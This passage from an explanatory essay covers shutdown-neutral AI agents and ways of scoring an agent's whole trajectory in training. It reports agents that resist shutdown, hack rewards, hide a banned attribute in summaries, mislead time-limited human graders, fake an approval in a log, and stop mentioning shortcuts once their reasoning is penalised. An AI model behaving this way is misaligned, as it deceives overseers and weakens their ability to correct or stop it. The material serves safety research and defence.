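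The critic's claim is therefore true of observation histories but false of trajectories that include the agent's actions. This exception offers little reassurance, because a typical utility function over action-observation histories favours what looks like random twitching, as in Shah's construction, and nobody would build such an agent. A designer wants one particular function, and how most other functions behave doesn't show whether that one is safe.

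Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, apply similar reasoning to agents after training. They consider an agent whose reward depends on states and who faces a situation unlike any it met in training. If a reward function fits the training and favours shutdown in the new situation, swapping the reward for being off with the reward for a state the agent could keep returning to gives another function that fits the training equally well. If the agent discounts the future only slightly, this new function favours avoiding shutdown. With $n$ states the agent could keep returning to, at least $n/(n+1)$ of the functions that fit the training then favour avoiding shutdown.

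Thorstad objects to treating all these functions as equally likely. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake probably won't steal an albino one, even if it has never seen one before. Current models generalise in this way, though imperfectly, so the fraction is not an estimate of how often real agents would resist shutdown.

### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

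Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes a more specific restriction called POST, or "preferences only between same-length trajectories", where length is the number of steps before shutdown. A POST agent may prefer converting 30 files in two steps to converting 20 in two steps. But it has no preference between a one-step trajectory and a two-step trajectory, however many files it converts in each, which means that it chooses between them at random.

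Valuing the two runs equally would not be enough, because the agent would then prefer the longer run if it contained one extra file. In Thornley's proposal, no improvement to a run, however large, makes the agent prefer it to a run of a different length. The agent's preferences are therefore incomplete, which violates the expected-utility theorem's condition that preferences rank every pair of options.

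A random choice between allowing and resisting shutdown would be dangerous. But a competent agent is never certain when shutdown will come, so whatever it does, it gives every possible length some probability. Thornley deals with such choices by adding further conditions:

- The agent has no preference between gambles unless they give some probability to exactly the same lengths.
- It doesn't pay to shift probability between results when it has no preference between them. Someone who doesn't mind which flavour of ice cream a wheel selects won't bribe the shop to rig the wheel.
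- It never takes an option if it prefers another one that is available.

The first two conditions imply that the agent never gives anything up to make one trajectory length more likely than another, a property Thornley calls neutrality. Together with the third, they imply that the agent won't resist shutdown if resisting leaves it worse off for at least one length and no better off for any other.

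Thornley then assumes that the agent maximises expected utility among runs of any one length, that its preferences are transitive, and that it satisfies a weak form of the rule about mixing options with a third possibility. The agent then chooses the option $X$ with the highest value of

$$\sum_{l} u_l(X_l)$$

where $X_l$ is what the option leads to if the run has length $l$, and $u_l$ is the agent's utility for runs of that length. An ordinary agent would multiply each term by $P(l \mid X)$, the probability of that length given the option. Thornley's agent knows these probabilities but ignores them.

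Suppose the company will probably switch off the file-converting agent after one step. The agent can delay the shutdown by using part of the first step to reroute the shutdown command, but it then converts two fewer files in that step.

| | Off after step 1 | Off after step 2 | Expected files | Neutral agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 10 files (90% likely) | 30 files (10% likely) | 12 | 10 + 30 = 40 |
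| Delay shutdown | 8 files (10% likely) | 28 files (90% likely) | 26 | 8 + 28 = 36 |

The ordinary agent delays the shutdown. The neutral agent allows it, because delaying costs two files whichever length the run turns out to have.

The neutral agent can still give up early results for larger ones later. If it could spend the whole first step writing a script and then convert 45 files in the second, that plan would score 0 + 45 = 45, so it would write the script. This would be a poor choice if the company were 90% likely to switch it off before the second step. The designer can correct this by scaling the utilities so that the agent acts as if the lengths had fixed probabilities of 90% and 10%. Allowing shutdown and converting files straight away is then worth 12, and writing the script is worth 4.5. The agent still can't account for its own effect on the probabilities.

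### Theft, robots and other loopholes

Ignoring these probabilities can make an agent reckless. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent that makes money for its user can earn 1 dollar honestly or steal 2. If it works honestly, it has a 99% chance of making another 100 dollars later, but if it steals, the chance is only 1%. Working is therefore worth 100 dollars on average and stealing about 3. The neutral agent steals anyway, because stealing brings in one dollar more for any given trajectory length. Thornley answers that people can then shut the agent down and retrain it to dislike theft, but this helps only if the first theft does little harm.

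A neutral agent can also resist shutdown if surviving would be evidence of its power. Suppose allowing shutdown yields 1 paperclip in a short run and 3 in a long one. Resisting yields none in a short run but 10 in a long one, because an agent that had successfully resisted would conclude that it was very capable. Adding the two outcomes gives 4 for allowing shutdown and 10 for resisting, so the agent resists. Thornley replies that surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would make only a feeble attempt. In his example, this raises its chance of surviving from 10% to 10.01%.

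The agent may also arrange in advance for something else to resist shutdown for it. In another example, it can build a robot that will prevent an early shutdown only if a coin toss goes well. The robot makes the good result more common among long runs, which raises their average value from $2.50 to $3.33, while short runs stay at $2. Thornley shows that the agent won't build the robot if it costs $1. But with the same numbers, it would build one that costs less than about $0.42. The proposal therefore depends on such arrangements being expensive or easy to notice.

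Another loophole comes from the definition of shutdown. Thornley counts only a specific signal as shutdown, so that a rubbish-collecting robot still has a reason to avoid being hit by a car. One critic points out that the agent also keeps its reasons to avoid other obstacles. If people might physically block a factory that a misaligned agent wants to build, the agent could gain by removing them first, or by hiding its plans if that were easiest. Neutrality would let people switch the agent off, but they would have to notice the danger in time.

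### Training agents to be neutral

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced a training method and tested it on simple agents in gridworlds. The agent plays the same level many times, and its reward in round $i$ is

$$q^{\,n-(i-1)/k}\;\frac{c}{m}$$

Here $c$ is the value of the coins the agent collects, $m$ is the most it could have collected in a run of the length it chose, $k$ is the number of possible lengths, and $n$ is how many times it has already chosen that length. The constant $q$ lies between 0 and 1. With two lengths and $q = 0.9$, if the agent chose the long run in round 1, its round 2 reward is multiplied by 0.95 if it chooses the long run again and by 1.05 if it switches. But it can't remember its earlier rounds, so it does best by choosing a length at random each time and then collecting as many coins as it can.

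In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) used this reward to train neural networks in gridworlds and to fine-tune two small language models. On new gridworlds, the networks collected 74% of the coins available for the trajectory length they chose, while networks trained with an ordinary reward collected 64% to 67%. Randomness may have kept the first group from memorising the training levels.

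The language models chose between short and long runs of office tasks such as writing a policy memo. Cullen and colleagues then let the models accept lower scores in order to influence the time of shutdown. In one example, a model writing a speech has a 60% chance of an early shutdown, with a score of 4, and a 40% chance of a late one, with a score of 9. It can cut the chance of early shutdown to 30%, but both scores then fall by 1. Doing so raises the expected score from 6.0 to 6.5, but a neutral agent would refuse.

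| | Qwen3-8B before | Qwen3-8B after | Llama-3.1-8B before | Llama-3.1-8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomness in choosing a length (1 is an even split) | 0.009 | 0.998 | 0.709 | 0.999 |
| Average probability of paying to influence shutdown | 62% | 30% | 42% | 23% |
| Share of questions on which paying was the likelier answer | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

The models were never trained on questions of the second kind, so the fall is evidence that one property leads to the other. But a neutral agent would never pay, and these models still assigned paying a probability of 23% to 30%. Llama also became less likely to influence shutdown when doing so would have improved the result at every length, which suggests that it had partly learned to avoid the option altogether. The questions included all the probabilities and scores, and the models only had to pick an answer. In an earlier version, a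 smaller Llama model could influence a human overseer to keep it running, and training reduced how often it did so from 91% to 47%.

Thorstad's main criticism is that neutrality makes agents less useful. In one gridworld, a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more, which gives it time to reach more coins. An ordinary agent presses the button. A neutral agent does so only half the time, and the loss can grow without limit as the longer run offers more coins. The measure used in training does not capture this loss, because it compares each run only with the best run of the same length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the total number of coins would be closer to what people mean by usefulness, but an agent trained to maximise it would learn to prefer longer runs.

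How much this matters depends on who decides when the agent stops. If a person can easily extend the run, the agent doesn't need to want more time. But if the agent has to ask, and asking has any downside for it, it won't ask even when its user would agree.

### What will capable agents care about?

These proposals would be of little use if every highly capable AI system cared only about the distant future. Byrnes thought that Yudkowsky and Soares expected this. Critics replied that both men think of utility as a function of whole possible worlds, including the past. The argument continued in 2025 and 2026, and Byrnes dropped the claim about Yudkowsky's views.

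The remaining disagreement was about which utility functions training is likely to produce. One critic agreed that capable systems would have utilities over whole trajectories, but expected training to favour simple ones. A function that really kept people in control might be complicated, and so unlikely to be learned. The critic also thought that a designer who leaves the trade-off between goals vague can imagine a different balance in each case, and so believe that the agent would behave well in all of them. Switching between two utility functions wouldn't help, because an agent using the first would have a reason to rewrite its code so that it never switched to the second.

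Byrnes conceded that no one had yet written the function down and that an attempt to do so might fail. But Byrnes replied that the agent wouldn't need to switch between functions, because its different preferences can always be combined into a single function.

Another participant argued that customers and developers will influence the answer. Many will prefer agents that follow rules or have limited powers, partly because they don't trust an agent to calculate the best result for the world, even if its values are good. At roughly human levels of ability, such limits needn't make an agent worse at its job. The participant expected this influence to weaken as systems approach superintelligence, which is when resistance to shutdown would be most dangerous.

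Thornley also argues that neutrality is simple. A developer can read the length of a run from a log, but has to judge whether people stayed in control during it. Neutrality should therefore be easier to reward correctly, and perhaps more likely to hold in unfamiliar situations. Cullen and colleagues have not yet tested this by comparing neutrality with other safety conditions.

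## What happens when training scores the path an AI agent takes?

The length of a run is easy to score, but most trajectory objectives concern things that logs don't record directly, such as whether an agent worked carefully. To train an agent on such an objective, developers have to turn each run into numbers. They do this by having people compare runs, scoring individual steps, checking events against formal rules, or giving a grader a written code of conduct. The agent then learns from these numbers, including any errors in them.

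### Comparing two runs

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of clips, each a second or two long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game. People picked the better clip, and a neural network learned a reward $\hat r$ for each step that would explain their choices:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{\sum_A \hat r}}{e^{\sum_A \hat r} + e^{\sum_B \hat r}}$$

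If the rewards in clip A add up to 2 more than those in clip B, people should choose A about 88% of the time. The agent trains on $\hat r$ and produces new clips, people compare them, and their choices improve the network's estimate. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of one person's time. Chatbot developers apply the same formula to whole replies, usually with a single reward for each reply.

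The formula assumes that people judge a clip by its summed reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions*, proposed that people judge it by regret, the reward the agent gave up by not acting as well as it could:

$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_0) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_k)\Big)$$

Here $V^*(s)$ is the most reward the agent could still get from state $s$, and the clip runs from $s_0$ to $s_k$. Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point per step and gains 50 on arrival:

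| Clip of three steps | Summed reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Starts one step from the destination, wanders, then arrives | 47 | 2 |
| Starts ten steps away and drives straight towards the destination | −3 | 0 |
| Starts ten steps away and drives in the opposite direction | −3 | 6 |

When paths are scored by summed reward, wandering near the destination scores by far the best, and driving towards it scores no better than driving away from it. Driving straight there scores best if paths are scored by regret instead.

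Knox and colleagues taught people a delivery game of this kind and then asked them to compare short routes. Across 1,812 comparisons, the regret formula gave people's actual choices a probability of about 57% (a geometric average), compared with 54% for summed reward and 50% for guessing. Even the regret formula left much of what people chose unexplained. The participants also knew the game's rewards and map, whereas someone comparing two long programming runs often doesn't know what the agent could have done instead, and may rely on the worst moment and the ending, as people do when they remember pain.

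If people judge by regret but the developer fits the summed-reward formula, the network approximately learns how much worse each action is than the best one available, rather than a reward (Knox et al., 2024, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*). An agent that picks the action with the highest number at each step will do well. But an agent that adds the numbers up over time can go wrong, because a small error may give a loop a slightly positive total, and the agent then keeps repeating the loop instead of finishing.

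Developers can also influence how people compare runs. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) found that people's comparisons moved towards either formula when researchers showed them the relevant quantity or taught them to use it. This makes the learned reward more accurate, as long as the chosen formula is a good way to judge runs.

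### Scoring each step of a solution

A developer training a language model to solve mathematics problems can reward the final answer or each step of the working. *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared these approaches on school-level problems. Both led to similar numbers of wrong answers, but they differed in how often faulty reasoning led to a right answer. Feedback on steps, from people or from a model that imitated them, helped cut the share of correct answers with a mistake in the working from 14.0% in the best earlier work to 3.4%.

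*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) then found that scoring steps also led to more correct final answers, on harder problems. People labelled 800,000 steps from 75,000 solutions, and a reward model learned to predict the labels. When used to choose among 1,860 attempts at each problem, it selected a correct answer 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a model trained on final answers alone and 69.6% for taking the most common answer. The reward models were used only to select finished solutions, so the experiment did not show what happens when a solver is trained against them.

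Human labels are expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced them with calculated scores. A model completes the solution several times from a given step. If six of eight completions reach the right answer, the step scores 0.75. Training on these scores raised a small model's accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1% on school-level problems and from 28.6% to 33.0% on competition problems.

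However, a step that contains a false statement can score well if the model usually recovers from it, because the calculation estimates the chance of final success. It therefore applies an outcome objective to each step. The human labels record whether each step is valid in itself, which is a different objective.

The developer must also decide how to combine the scores:

| Solution | Step scores | Sum | Product | Lowest |
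|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and sound | 0.95 three times | 2.85 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Padded | 0.90 ten times | 9.00 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| One false step | 0.95, 0.10, 0.95 | 2.00 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Adding up the scores for each step rewards a model for padding its answer with extra steps. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, found that models learned to repeat correct but pointless steps. One of their fixes rewards the difference between neighbouring scores, so the total depends only on the first and last scores, as with other rewards for progress.

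In *Stop Summation* (2025), Jie Cheng and colleagues instead score the rest of a solution by its worst step. In their experiments, training with summed scores collapsed almost immediately, while the worst-step rule matched the performance of training on checked final answers with about 30% of the training steps. This rule isn't separable, because improving one step doesn't raise the score if another step is worse.

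Many developers went back to scoring outcomes. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a model that learned mainly from whether its final answers were correct, with a small reward for format. Its accuracy on a mathematics competition for strong school pupils rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek-AI had also tried reward models that score each step, but found it hard to define a step, check it, and stop the model being trained from exploiting the reward model. Outcome scoring suits mathematics unusually well because a wrong method does no damage on the way to a right answer, whereas an agent with access to customers' accounts could do damage even if it reached the right outcome.

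Agents also take many more actions per reward, so it is hard to tell which action deserves the credit. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) runs each task several times, finds states that more than one run reached, and compares what followed from the different actions taken there. Compared with crediting every action in a run equally, this improved results by more than 12% on household tasks in a text game and more than 9% on simulated shopping.

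Like Ma and colleagues' reward for acceptance checks, this method makes learning more efficient without changing what counts as success. If an unauthorised deletion leads to a high final score, the agent still gets credit for the deletion. *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found another limit: without rewards that took account of the reasoning, agents trained over many turns tended to settle on shallow strategies or describe situations that didn't match their environment. Google later found, however, that rewarding written reasoning has its own danger.

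### Approving a step by its foreseen consequences

Suppose an agent writes tests for a clean-up script, then writes the script, and is rewarded for the share of tests the script passes. The script would score 0.7 on thorough tests and 1 on trivial ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the reward to the agent's choice of tests as well, so the agent learns to write trivial tests.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a way to prevent this in *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Each action earns only its immediate reward and an overseer's approval:

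$$\text{credit for } a_t = r(s_t, a_t) + A(s_t, a_t)$$

The overseer sets $A$ by predicting how useful the action will be, before seeing what the agent does next. If the overseer scores thorough tests 0.9 and trivial tests 0.2, and writing tests earns no immediate reward, the agent writes thorough tests. The script's later score has no effect on how the agent writes the tests. Because the overseer looks ahead, the agent can still carry out long plans, but only ones the overseer can recognise as good.

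Farquhar, Varma and colleagues tested training with approval in three settings. In one, a language model wrote tests and then code, and ordinary training led it to write tests that were easy to pass. In another, a model summarised loan applications and then decided on them. Its reward was based on biased past decisions, and the summary was supposed to leave out the applicant's nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in its summary so that it could use it in the decision. In the third, a gridworld, an agent learned to block a camera so that it could push more boxes into a hole than it should. Models trained with approval did not learn any of these strategies.

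The method can't prevent a trick that earns a high score in a single step, and it steers the agent away from good plans whose merits the overseer fails to see. It also depends on the overseer judging actions before seeing their results, because approving whatever led to a high score restores the original incentive. Developers could restore it without noticing by training an approval model on past successes.

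### An automaton for "ask before deleting"

Some rules don't need a forecast, because a program can tell from a list of events whether the agent has broken them. Temporal logic is a language for writing such rules precisely. With W for "weak until", the rule that nobody's archive disappears before they approve is

$$\neg\,\text{delete}\;\; \mathsf{W}\;\; \text{approve}$$

This formula allows runs in which approval comes before any deletion and runs in which the agent never deletes anything. It does not restrict deletions after the first approval, so a designer who wants the agent to get new approval for each deletion needs a longer formula or a small state machine.

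Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues introduced reward machines in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A reward machine has a few internal states. A detector watches the environment for named events, and each event moves the machine to a new state and may produce a reward. For the archive, three states are enough:

| Machine's state | Owner approves | Owner withdraws approval | Agent deletes the archive |
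|---|---|---|---|
| No permission | Go to "permission" | Stay | Go to "violated", reward −100 |
| Permission | Stay | Go to "no permission" | Go to "no permission", reward 0 |
| Violated | Stay | Stay | Stay, reward −100 |

The machine starts in the "no permission" state. In the detour, the agent's first action moves the machine to "violated", and restoring the archive doesn't move it back. In the clean run, the machine stays in "no permission" because clearing the cache isn't one of the named events. The designer adds these rewards to the ordinary reward for freeing space.

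This is a human-readable form of state augmentation. The disk described earlier has eight conditions and the machine has three states, so the agent has 8 × 3 = 24 combined states, and its reward is Markov in the combined state. The agent can also learn faster because it has access to the machine. After one deletion, it can calculate the reward the same deletion would have earned in each of the three machine states and update its estimates for all of them. Toro Icarte and colleagues used this in several small environments and proved that their method learns the best policy when the agent can keep a table of all its states. Some common ways of splitting a task into parts can settle on a worse policy.

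A large enough reward for space could still outweigh the −100, so a designer may prefer to use the same machine to block the action. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) does something similar for language-model agents. Each of its rules specifies an event to watch for, a condition to check and a response, such as asking the user. The rules prevented more than 90% of unsafe runs by programming agents. They act while the agent runs, so they work even if training hasn't taught the agent to follow them.

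The weak point is the detector. Recognising a deletion command is easy, but deciding whether "fine, do what you need to" approves the deletion takes judgement. And if the agent can write to the log where the detector looks for approvals, it can satisfy the machine by adding an approval itself.

### Written rules of conduct

Most rules that companies care about, such as "don't mislead customers", have no reliable detector, so developers write them in ordinary language and have a model apply them.

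In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic used a short list of principles in two ways. First, they had a model answer requests, criticise each answer against a principle and rewrite it, and then they trained the model on the rewritten answers. Next, a model used the same principles to compare pairs of new answers, and these comparisons replaced human ones in training a reward model.

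OpenAI's *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024) also teaches the model the text of the rules. A model is given the rules and reasons about how they apply to a request, and a grader keeps the best examples. The developers then train the model on these examples with the rules removed from the prompt, so it learns to recall the rules. In later training, a grader that has the rules scores the model's answers but isn't shown its reasoning, because OpenAI did not want to reward reasoning for looking good.

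Training that scores an agent's path can change its behaviour a great deal. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) taught two OpenAI models rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking instructions or hiding relevant information. Across more than 180 test situations unlike those in training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini, both since superseded. But the trained models also recognised more often that they were being tested, and models behaved better when they recognised this, so the real improvement is probably smaller.

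Microsoft has drafted rules of this kind for its own models. Its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. The 37-page draft is meant to guide model development in 2027 and beyond (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, described it as a constitution of sorts for future models (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*). Microsoft had not used the draft in training at the time of publication, so there is no evidence yet of how well models follow it.

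Suppose an agent has to free 30 gigabytes, and a lock protects the archive:

| Run | Score for the outcome | Under the draft code |
|---|---|---|
| Finds other files it may delete | 1 | Succeeds |
| Finds none and reports failure | 0 | Fails acceptably |
| Gets round the lock and deletes the archive | 1 | Breaks the code |

An outcome score treats getting round the lock as a success and the honest report as a failure. The code reverses their order. A developer could write this as a reward of 0 for honest failure and a penalty of $c$ for a violation. But the grader has to notice the violation. If it does so with probability $q$, and otherwise gives the agent 1 for success, then getting round the lock is worth

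$$(1-q) - qc$$

on average. The honest report is better only if $c$ exceeds $(1-q)/q$. A grader that catches 95% of violations needs a penalty of just over 0.05, while one that catches 10% needs a penalty of more than 9. A large penalty also has a cost, because a grader that sometimes mistakes permitted actions for violations will teach the agent to give up on tasks it could have finished properly.

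### The path taken and the path the scorer can see

The calculation treats $q$ as fixed, but an agent in training can lower it. No grader scores a trajectory directly. It scores a record of the trajectory, $O(\tau)$:

$$\text{reward} = g\big(O(\tau)\big)$$

Two runs that leave the same record earn the same reward, whatever else happened in them. Training can therefore stop violations from appearing in the record while the agent still commits them.

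In an early example from Christiano and colleagues' method, people watched video of a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp a ball. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to be holding it. Limited time can also lead people to approve of failures. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to check each answer. After training on human approval, a model was no better at the tasks, but people accepted its wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 on programming.

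One response is to show the grader the model's reasoning as well as its actions. Current models write out their reasoning before they act, and it often reveals a plan to cheat. Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026) describes OpenAI research from 2025 on a model that quit programming tests early to make it look as if it had passed. A monitor given only the model's actions caught 60% of these cases, while one also given its reasoning caught 95%. In the formula above, that improvement would reduce the penalty needed from 0.67 to about 0.05.

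Those rates hold for a monitor whose verdicts don't affect training. When OpenAI penalised another model for reasoning about cheating, the model cheated less but didn't stop, and it no longer mentioned the cheating.

Google has since reported the same effect from an accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe how a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts was applied by mistake to a model's written reasoning. In reinforcement learning, a shortcut of this kind is called reward hacking, because the model gets the reward without doing the task as intended. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's safety report. To estimate the effect, Google analysed a small training run that was not part of any production model:

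| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the penalty was working. If the signs in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. The model would have left about 46 of those unmentioned in its reasoning, compared with 11 at the start. Mentioned shortcuts would have fallen only from 89 to 80, much less than the drop in the vocabulary, so the model also seems to have written less about the shortcuts it did mention.

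Google compared this with a similar run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the scorer. In that run, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused it to stop mentioning them in the first run. One small run can't show how large the effect would be in a production model, but the result is consistent with OpenAI's. Google cites the incident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

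Models can leave out of their written reasoning what influenced their answers, even when training doesn't penalize that reasoning. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes tests in which researchers added hints to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match a hint, it acknowledged using the hint only about a quarter of the time. In a further experiment, models learned to exploit faults in their reward on more than 99% of problems, but in most settings they mentioned this less than 2% of the time. Models also differ in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at this, and that nobody knew it when Google released the model because the relevant test did not yet exist.

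Graders may also be able to use a model's internal activity. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear signal in this activity that accompanies reward hacking. The researchers built small programs, called probes, that read the activity and detect reward hacking as it happens. A probe can detect a shortcut that the model never mentions. But if developers used the probe's output as a penalty in training, the model could learn to take shortcuts in ways that the probe doesn't detect, just as Google's model learned to leave them out of its reasoning. To keep the probe informative, developers can use it to find and fix faulty tasks, and base the reward on what the agent did.
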